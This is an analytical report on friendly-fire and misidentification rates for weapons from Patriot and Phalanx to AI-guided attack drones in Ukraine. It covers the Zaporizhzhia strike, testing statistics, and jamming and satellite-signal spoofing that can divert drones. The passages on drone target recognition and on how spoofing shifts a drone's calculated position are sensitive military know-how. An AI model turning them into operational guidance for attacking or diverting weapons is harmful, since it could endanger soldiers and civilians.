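The Patriot's error rate was very low as a share of coalition flights but high as a share of US Patriot engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or about one in 20,500. Those two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 US engagements.

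Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The share of a weapon's attacks that fall on friends is F / (F + E), where F is the number of friends it attacks and E the number of enemies. Here that is 2 / (2 + 9). F depends on both the error rate and the number of friends the weapon could mistake for enemies. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate produces a large share of attacks on friends.

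To bring that share down to 5 percent against the same nine missiles, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 87,000 sorties, less than a quarter of its actual error rate. Reaching 1 percent would have required a rate of about one in 450,000. But if Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 percent. The 18 percent therefore depends as much on how few missiles Iraq fired as on how Patriot performed.

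The rate per sortie is also rough. Many of the 41,000 flights never passed near a Patriot battery. If only a quarter came near one, the error rate for those flights was about one in 5,000. But some 60 batteries were in the field, and a single flight could pass several. Over the two million encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft assumed earlier, two errors would be a rate of one in a million, a hundred times lower than the rate in Scharre's illustration.

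Two events are also very few to base a rate on. Two shootdowns would be unsurprising if the true average for such a campaign were anywhere from about a quarter of a shootdown to seven, or from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. Even this range assumes that the incidents were independent, but both batteries belonged to the same army, used the same kind of equipment and had the same sort of training. The precaution taken after the first shootdown also helped cause the second.

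### Torpedoes and guns

Simpler machines have killed more of their own operators. In March 1944 the American submarine *Tullibee* fired torpedoes at a Japanese convoy near Palau, and one apparently ran in a circle and hit her. One man survived. In October a torpedo from the *Tang* did the same in the Formosa Strait. Her captain, Richard O'Kane, saw it turn and tried to swing the submarine out of its path, but it struck her stern seconds later. Nine of the crew survived. These torpedoes were designed to hold a set course using a gyroscope, not to home in on targets, and either the gyroscope or the rudder failed.

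Germany's acoustic torpedo, which entered service in 1943, homed in on the noise of ships' propellers and could not tell a British escort from the U-boat that had fired it. The German navy therefore had its submarines dive and go quiet after launching one. Some histories attribute the loss of two U-boats that disappeared in the Atlantic to these torpedoes, but there were no survivors or witnesses, so this is little more than a guess.

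The Phalanx gun has hit friendly forces in three different ways. In a 1989 exercise off the American east coast, the gun on the USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of the nearby ship *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. The gun had the right target, but its logic did not account for the ship in the line of fire.

In February 1991, Iraq fired missiles at the battleship *Missouri*, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was set to pick targets automatically. It mistook the chaff for a target and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri* without hurting anyone.

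In the 1996 case, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was practising with the US Navy in the Pacific. An American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the ship to shoot at, but the ship's automated gun locked on to the aircraft and hit it. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within range, so the accident resulted from a person's mistimed order as well as the gun's targeting error.

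In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun on a training range at Lohatla swung out of its assigned sector and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine South African soldiers. Because a computer can aim this type of gun, early news stories described a robot cannon out of control and speculated about its software. But the South African military's inquiry blamed a sheared pin, a mechanical fault that could cause a similar accident in a gun with no computer.

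We can't calculate error rates from these cases because nobody has published how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode or how many torpedoes submarines fired under comparable conditions. All of the cases happened within a few miles of the weapon, which shows that the distance between a weapon and friendly forces matters a great deal.

### When the crew makes the decision

Requiring a person to approve the shot has not prevented the same kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an airliner that its crew took for an attacking fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code.

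The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the errors to stress and expectation. The design was also partly to blame. Aegis had collected the right information, but its large displays did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as numbers on a small separate screen and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing, so the captain did not receive the information in a usable form.

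The equipment was also faulty in the *Gettysburg* case. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for one of those missiles and fired at it. The jet's crew saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected.

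A minute later the *Gettysburg* fired at another returning F/A-18. Its pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone in the air radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page investigation, the carrier group staff officer responsible for monitoring the battle then let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), reports no deaths or major injuries.

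Several safeguards had failed before the launch. The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) worked only intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

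The Navy still held the captain responsible. Its investigators judged that he was wrong to shoot given all the information available to him, even though the IFF fault had deprived him of the most useful data. They also found that the officers around him had not challenged the mistake firmly enough.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. On crewed ships it caused only one shootdown and one near miss, perhaps because other crews noticed something wrong or never faced the same combination of faults. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

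The Kuwait shootdowns show how easily people can blame a machine before they have the facts. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said all six aircrew were safe. That wording suggested ground-based missiles. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* quoted a puzzled former service member on the support the United States gives allies that operate the Patriot missile system.

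Other reports soon pointed to a pilot. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, Air & Space Forces Magazine cited unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 fired three missiles, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), which could not confirm the story. The cause has not been published. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists three jets lost to friendly fire but does not explain why. If the sources are right, one person made the same mistake three times in a row, and the incident is not evidence about autonomous weapons.

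A week later, on 9 March, an explosion damaged homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood in Bahrain. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, conclude from videos and photographs, with moderate to high confidence, that an American-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood at the time and that its explosion at low altitude did most of the damage. Nobody found debris from an Iranian drone there. This was not necessarily a case of mistaken identity, because an interceptor fired at a real target can still harm the people underneath it.

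### Losing a drone, and missing one

The closest case to an offensive drone going astray came in October 2024, when a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy combat drone about the size of a fighter, flew towards Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. A Russian warplane accompanying it shot it down. Observers inferred that the Russians had lost control of the drone and did not want Ukraine to capture it intact. Russia has not explained the incident, and there is no sign that the drone attacked anyone. Few smaller drones fly alongside an armed aircraft that could shoot them down if they went astray.

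Making weapons slower to fire on possible friends also raises the risk of letting an enemy through. On 28 January 2024, a drone from an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Officials first said that the base might have mistaken it for an American drone due back at the same time. Later accounts suggested that it had flown too low for the base's sensors to detect, so the base may not have misidentified it. But the first explanation was plausible, because the easiest way for a base to avoid shooting down its own returning drones is to hold fire when one is expected.

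### Do people hit their own side less often?

Soldiers and pilots also attack their own side regularly. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, according to *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Military writers had long put the share in earlier wars at about 2 percent, but the study describes that figure as far too low and suggests that 15 to 20 percent might be normal.

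The Gulf War's 24 percent is a share of deaths, while Patriot's 18 percent is a share of engagements, so comparing them doesn't show that machines do better. The Gulf War figure is high for the same reason as Patriot's. Iraqi forces killed few Americans, so the deaths that Americans caused made up a larger share of the total.

The 2003 campaign allows a somewhat closer comparison, because pilots were making decisions in the same war. American aircraft attacked their own side on the ground at least four times. The F-16 fired on the Patriot battery, A-10 attack jets fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah and on a British armoured patrol near Basra, and aircraft bombed a convoy of Kurdish fighters and American special forces in the north. That is at least twice as many incidents as Patriot's two shootdowns, at a rate of about one attack per 10,000 sorties.

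Even so, the pilots may have been more careful. They carried out thousands of attacks on ground targets, while US Patriot units fired at only 11 objects, so the pilots' share of wrong attacks was far below 18 percent. But the Patriot units had many more chances to mistake a friend for an enemy and usually held fire. Neither measure shows who was better at telling friend from foe, because the pilots and the Patriot crews faced different targets.

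People can also fail in the circumstances in which machines fail. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots got no valid IFF reply, flew past to check visually, and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. The crew of a radar plane that was supposed to track friendly aircraft did not stop them. It was daylight, the helicopters posed no threat, and no computer had recommended the attack.

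### How far this applies to attack drones

Most of the weapons in these cases were defensive, followed rules that engineers had written, and had a crew nearby. An offensive autonomous weapon has no crew nearby and often relies on software that learned from data instead of following written rules. Patriot's errors came from categories that experts could inspect and that tests had already shown to be flawed. Software that learned from images is harder to inspect, and tests are less likely to reveal its flaws in advance.

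The figures are also hard to apply to weapons without crews. Crews contributed to several of the accidents, but they must have prevented others, and public inquiries seldom mention shots that someone stopped in time. Without knowing how often crews did this, nobody can calculate how many friendly aircraft Patriot would have shot down without them.

An attack drone also meets a different mix of targets. Patriot had to pick out a few enemy targets among many friendly aircraft, but a drone that crosses the front line finds mostly enemies. Suppose a group of drones would attack one in every 100 friendly vehicles they saw, a terrible rate by Patriot's standards. If they came across 20 friendly vehicles and correctly attacked 900 enemy ones, they would make an average of 0.2 attacks on their own side, or about one in 4,500 of their attacks. These numbers are only illustrative, but the different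 mix of targets explains why an army might tolerate recognition software in an attack drone that it would never put in an air defence battery.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for civilians. If the drones also saw 2,000 civilian vehicles and mistook one in 100 for a target, they would attack 20 of them. The number of civilians varies greatly along the front in Ukraine, where AI-guided drones operate, so the same error rate could lead to almost no mistaken attacks in an abandoned treeline and many in an inhabited town.

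## How reliable are the AI-guided attack drones now in use?

No reliable public figures exist for how often AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine pick the wrong target. Published hit rates mostly measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person already picked. A drone that has to find its own target can also fail at several earlier points.

### From launch to impact

Before launch, the crew loads the drone's computer with a route, pictures of the ground along it and recognition software. In flight, the computer finds the drone's position by matching the camera's view of the ground to the stored pictures, so it doesn't need satellite navigation, which both the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam. Russia's V2U attack drone navigates this way, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's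 Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can correct its position after getting lost by recognising features such as crossroads. Between matches, a drone estimates its own movement, and the error grows until the next match. Snow, smoke or fresh craters can make the ground look different from the stored pictures.

Near the target area, the software starts looking for objects in broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person", which its makers have trained it to recognize using thousands of images. It gives each possible match in a frame a confidence score and treats anything above a preset score as a possible target. The drone attacks more things that are not targets if the makers set that score low, and flies past more real targets if they set it high.

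Russian and Ukrainian forces often drive the same models of truck, so whether friendly trucks are safe depends mainly on where the crew sends the drone.

Distance makes it even harder for a drone to tell whose vehicle it is seeing. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a six-metre vehicle seen from the side at 500 metres would be about 20 pixels wide, and a one-metre identification mark on its side would be about three. That may be enough to detect a vehicle but not to tell whose it is. At 50 metres the vehicle would be about 200 pixels wide, but by then the drone may be only two or three seconds from impact.

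Once the software has chosen an object, it locks on, meaning it finds the same object again in each new video frame. If smoke or a tree hides the object, the lock may fail or jump to something similar nearby. The drone steers to keep the object in view until it hits. To avoid a wire or building in the way, it must also estimate how far away things are, which is difficult with a single camera.

Last-mile autonomy covers only locking onto the target and the final approach. In a drone that also chooses its target, the software does everything after launch, and an error at any stage can make the attack fail.

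### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One of them hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives this account, which draws on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

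The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers. Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the Times that nobody was flying them. They gave several reasons, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals.
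- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These are small computers for robots and image recognition that cost a few hundred dollars or less.
- The module's contents were not encrypted. Specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and the code that specified which kinds of object it should attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it chose a target, because a drone without a radio link can also fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that it did choose one is the code, which the public knows about through Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).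 The photographs can't show what software the modules ran.

Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine is also at war with the country it accuses. Even so, the account is probably right in outline. Investigators had more than fragments to examine, because some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The claim was also not invented to explain the deaths. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya there in large numbers. He warned that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer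 protect people.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the operators launched the drone towards a petrol station, and the software picked the exact object to hit. This was most likely one of the station's propane tanks, which the drone's makers had trained it to recognise. The drone then failed to clear an apartment building on its way in. If this is correct, the software may have chosen the target its makers wanted rather than mistaking the three people for one, and the deaths followed from a failure in the final approach.

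A better route or a way of detecting obstacles might have prevented that failure, but better recognition software would not have. A pilot with a video link could perhaps have steered around the building or turned away, but pilots also crash drones into buildings, especially when jamming breaks up the picture. A successful attack on a propane tank at a city petrol station could have killed more people than this crash did. The strike is therefore strong evidence that armies are sending such drones into places full of civilians, but weak evidence about how often the software picks the wrong target.

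How much the software chose is also debatable. If the operators chose the petrol station and the software only picked an aim point on it, the drone was close to a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. If the operators gave it an area and let it attack any propane tank it found there, it was an autonomous weapon. Hindustan Times describes the second arrangement, while The Insider says the operators had directed the drone towards a specific station. Both reports could be true, because a drone sent to one station could still attack a similar tank nearby if it lost its way.

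### Two earlier claims

Ukraine may have used such weapons in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in an interview published by New Scientist on 10 June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and switched to a "Terminator mode", searching an area and attacking whatever they found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Piloted drones sent afterwards found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

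UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it is unlikely to, because Ukraine's official rules require a person to verify targets. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he gains from a reputation for advanced technology, but he was also admitting to something that his country's rules forbid.

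Even if he is right about everything he saw, the test reveals little about reliability. Nobody watched the drones attack. The soldiers and the truck were in one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, so something else could have hit them. If the drones did hit them, ten drones destroyed perhaps two or three targets, and nobody has said what happened to the other drones. They may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that nobody saw on the later flights.

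The drones in the test were also not meant to tell friends from enemies. Kokhanovskyy said that they would kill everything they saw, so the only way to protect Ukrainian soldiers and civilians was to keep them out of the area. UNIAN's *Ukraine held a test in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers*, a Ukrainian-language report based on an Ars Technica article, says that such a mission needs careful planning and risks friendly fire and attacks on civilians. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

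The other claim comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, which said that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or offer evidence that one had been choosing its own targets, though many news outlets took the report to mean that a drone had killed people without being told to. The head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 said it could not attack without an operator's command. The Libyan case therefore cannot show how well the drone's software worked.

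### What the hit rates measure

The evidence on last-mile autonomy is better, though much of it comes from people with an interest in good results. CSIS reported in 2025 that drones under manual control hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that autonomous navigation raised this to about 70 to 80 percent. The manual rate is low mainly because a drone often loses its radio link just before impact, and a pilot who cannot see the target usually misses.

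The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its TFL-1 module, which locks on to a target after a pilot has chosen it, raises hit rates two to five times. A fivefold increase is possible only for crews that previously hit no more than 20 percent of their targets. The company also says that the module costs from $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. On the least favourable of these figures, an army would pay 20 percent more for each drone and get twice as many hits, so each hit would cost 40 percent less. An army short of drones would have a strong reason to buy the module even if the company had exaggerated somewhat.

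In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That number would also rise tenfold if units flew ten times as many AI-guided drones with the same hit rate, so the increase doesn't measure reliability.

Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a trial whose result the ministry announced at the same time. (Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's programme for supporting defence technology.) Seven companies entered large multirotor drones that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away, then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry's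 testers recommended their products for purchase.

This test is more useful than a company's own demonstration because it uses a moving target and sets a minimum distance. But three attempts are very few. If attempts are independent, a drone with a true hit rate of h has a 3h² − 2h³ chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts.

| True hit rate | Chance that one company passes | Average number of passes among seven |
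|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 78% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 97% | 6.8 |

Six passes out of seven fits a typical hit rate of 70 to 90 percent, which agrees with the CSIS figures. But a drone that hits only half the time also has an even chance of passing, so a pass is weak evidence that any one product is reliable.

The trial is even less useful for judging whether the drones would attack the wrong targets. The published conditions mention no decoys, friendly vehicles or civilian cars, so a drone that locks on to any vehicle could have passed. The ministry says that a person decides when to use the technology. In ordinary last-mile use, a person would also pick the vehicle, so this kind of trial makes sense for that purpose, but not for a drone that chooses its own targets.

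UNITED24 Media mentions success rates of up to 95 percent for AI-assisted interceptor drones. These drones attack other drones in the air, usually against an open background and with few civilians who could be mistaken for the target, so the figure doesn't apply to attacks on the ground.

### When conditions change

American trials have produced several failures, but in most of the public ones the weapons stopped or crashed. The Navy's drone boats idled or collided. Reuters reported in November 2025 that two Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, had crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida. In July 2026, many of Ukraine's new generation of interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and some came down in fields and forests, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*.

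A crash on a test range usually harms no one, but an armed drone that crashes in a town can kill people, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did. An army that counts only wrong choices of target as failures would leave out these deaths.

Recognition software can also do much worse when the view changes, as the US Air Force found with its missile recogniser. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes another example, from a US military research programme. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect approaching people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Then eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, although a human guard would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box.

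Civilian researchers have measured the effect more carefully. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual positions, backgrounds and camera angles. Leading recognition programs were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on a standard set of photographs. Larger programs have since closed much of that gap, so the figure overstates the drop for the best software of 2026. But attack drones may not carry the best software. Bondar told Nover in an interview that it makes little sense to install an expensive computer in something that flies once (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Developers therefore use small programs on cheap chips.

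Ukraine has an unusual advantage because its drones produce an estimated two million hours of footage from the front, which developers can use to train AI. But Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that early forms of AI autonomy adapted poorly to fast-changing conditions. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

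These tests cannot be turned into an error rate for the front. A drone whose software fails to detect a disguised vehicle may fly past it, which protects bystanders. The dangerous error is a false positive, when the software labels a harmless object or a friendly soldier as a target. In her March 2025 interview with Nover, Bondar said that Ukrainian units would not allow full autonomy because mistakes and false positives were still far too common. She didn't give a number, and the software has changed since. But she had spoken with people in every branch of the Ukrainian military, and they had good reason to want a drone that worked without a pilot.

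### Has one attacked its own troops?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI-guided attack drone choosing and striking its own side's troops. In the closest case, which Bondar mentioned to Nover, recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the mistake helped persuade the Ukrainians to keep a person in charge of the final decision. Bondar did not say when or where it happened, or how many such mistakes there had been.

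Few incidents have been reported partly because few have happened. Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine attack a target that a pilot has chosen, and they fly away from their own lines. Drones that choose their own targets are recent and seem to be much rarer. Russia's V2U has been in combat since February 2025, and CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses the claim that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system. Nobody has published how many of these drones have flown, or how many passed near Russian soldiers.

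But such an attack could easily happen without anyone outside the unit hearing of it. The drone destroys itself when it explodes, and if it had no radio link, there is no video and no operator who saw the target. Small Wars Journal makes this point about violations of the laws of war, but it applies equally to friendly fire. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could read the software only because the module was unencrypted. In a friendly-fire case, the army that made the mistake would be investigating itself and would have little reason to publish what it found. A Ukrainian unit would also have to admit that it had broken the rule on human verification.

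Survivors of a drone strike might not know whose drone hit them, because soldiers at the front often cannot tell whose drone is approaching. UNIAN's *Ukrainian fighters destroy their own drones in the chaos of war*, a Ukrainian-language report, cites soldiers who, as a precaution, shoot down or jam any drone they see, and says it is unclear how many of their own they destroy. Russian soldiers do the same, and some then pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian forces shoot down own drones then claim them as trophies*. If soldiers misidentify drones they have shot down and can pick up, a squad hit by a drone that was destroyed in the explosion will naturally blame the enemy.

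The lack of a documented case is some evidence that these attacks are not common, because a large or repeated one would be hard to hide, but it is poor evidence that none has ever happened.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that its drone attacks a friendly vehicle less than once in 10,000 encounters. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a test produces no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The army would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

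The rule follows from probability. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The army wants enough trials that a drone with p = 1/10,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 3/p when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The exact answer for this drone is 29,956 trials. If one failure occurs, the army needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

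For comparison, the Ukrainian trial in September involved at most 21 attempts. Even if all of them had been fair tests of telling friend from foe, and no drone had made a mistake, the true error rate could still have been as high as 13 percent. A single company with three successes in three attempts could have a failure rate as high as 63 percent. (The shortcut is too rough for such small numbers, so these figures come from the full formula.)

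A flight over an empty field doesn't test whether the drone will attack a friendly truck, so the army has to count only encounters with friendly trucks as trials. If one combat flight in 20 produced such an encounter, 30,000 encounters would take about 600,000 flights. Armies that use drones on the scale of this war could fly that many, but they would have to find out what each drone did.

Unreported mistakes would raise the number further. Suppose an army learns of only one in ten wrong attacks, because the rest leave no evidence. It would then need about 300,000 encounters without a *reported* failure to reach the same confidence. An army that doesn't know what share of wrong attacks it learns of can't calculate the number.

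A cheaper method, because nobody has to build or crash a drone, is to replay recorded video to the recognition software and see what it would have attacked. Footage from the front could supply many thousands of encounters. But many frames of one truck add little, as do repeated test flights on a single range, so the footage has to cover different vehicles, places, seasons and weather. Replays also test only the choice of target, so they would not have caught the incident involving the building in Zaporizhzhia.

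Software updates add another problem, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. An army could test each new version on the same footage, but if the developers keep adjusting the software until it passes, it may end up handling those recordings well and little else. The testers would need footage that the developers have never seen. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's camouflage may have to choose between waiting for test results and sending drones whose software hasn't been tested nearly enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

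## Could an enemy make a weapon attack its owners?

An enemy can interfere with a weapon to disable it, divert it, or make it attack its owner's forces. In Ukraine, both armies disable drones constantly, and hundreds of diverted drones have ended up in the wrong country. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy making a drone attack the army that launched it.

An enemy has to do more to divert a weapon than to disable it, and more still to make it attack its owners. To disable it, the enemy only has to cut off something it needs, such as its pilot's commands. To divert it, the enemy has to feed it false information that its software accepts. To make it attack its owners, the enemy also has to get it to where they are, with a working warhead, and make it hit them rather than something nearby.

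### Jamming

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. It can block the pilot's commands, the drone's video or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. A piloted drone that loses its link may hover, land, turn back or crash, depending on its settings. Jamming is routine in combat. Russia has mounted jammers on some of its long-range attack drones to disrupt Ukrainian interceptors, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

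Jamming a weapon's radio link can't give it a new target, but it can stop the crew from correcting a mistake. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes combat footage in which a Ukrainian drone lost its signal several times and software guided the final approach to a locked target. If the pilot of such a drone realised in the last seconds that its target was friendly, jamming could prevent them from calling off the attack.

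### False satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Spoofing replaces these signals with imitations, so the receiver calculates the wrong position and the autopilot steers by it.

Suppose a drone is flying to a target at T, and false signals add an error e to every position it calculates. The drone dives when its calculated position equals T, which happens when its true position is T − e. If the error is 40 kilometres to the east, the drone comes down 40 kilometres west of its target. To bring it down on a chosen point P, the spoofing crew needs an error of T − P, but the crew rarely knows T. The crew could track the drone by radar and keep adjusting the error, but only while the drone stays within range of the crew's transmitters.

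The best combat evidence concerns the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds in large numbers. On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine reported shooting down 52 and listed another 50 as "lost", meaning they neither reached their targets nor fell to air defences. In *Lost and spoofed*, Vakulina (2024) attributes the 50 losses largely to spoofing. Two months earlier, only 23 of 105 were lost. UNITED24 Media reports a Ukrainian claim that 95 of the 188 drones in an attack on 26 November were diverted.

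The "lost" category probably includes some drones that broke down or ran out of fuel, so these figures may overstate the effect of spoofing. A count by the Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, is better evidence of diversion. It recorded 9 Russian drones entering Belarus in July 2024, then 12, 27 and 49 in the next three months, and 151 in November. Russia launched more than 2,500 drones that November, so about 6 percent flew into its own ally's territory. Belarus scrambled fighter jets in response.

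John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Vakulina that so many went to Belarus instead of back to Russia because a spoofing crew has to change a drone's course gradually, since a sudden reversal would be too obvious. Ukraine can also make some Shaheds land, according to a UNITED24 Media report on findings by the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) describes such landings a year later. But neither source documents a Shahed that Ukraine steered into Russian troops.

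Two earlier cases involved finer control. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, nearly intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its links and used false satellite signals to make it land, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The following June, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite signals to a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. Its receiver calculated that it was rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards until a safety pilot took over just above the ground. The test showed that someone outside the crew could steer a drone, but this one used unencrypted civilian signals, and the team knew exactly where it was.

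### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

Ukraine's allies have had a similar problem with Ukrainian drones. On 25 March 2026, a drone carrying explosives hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Other drones came down in Lithuania and Latvia that week. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), the Polish research institute OSW considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause of all three incidents.

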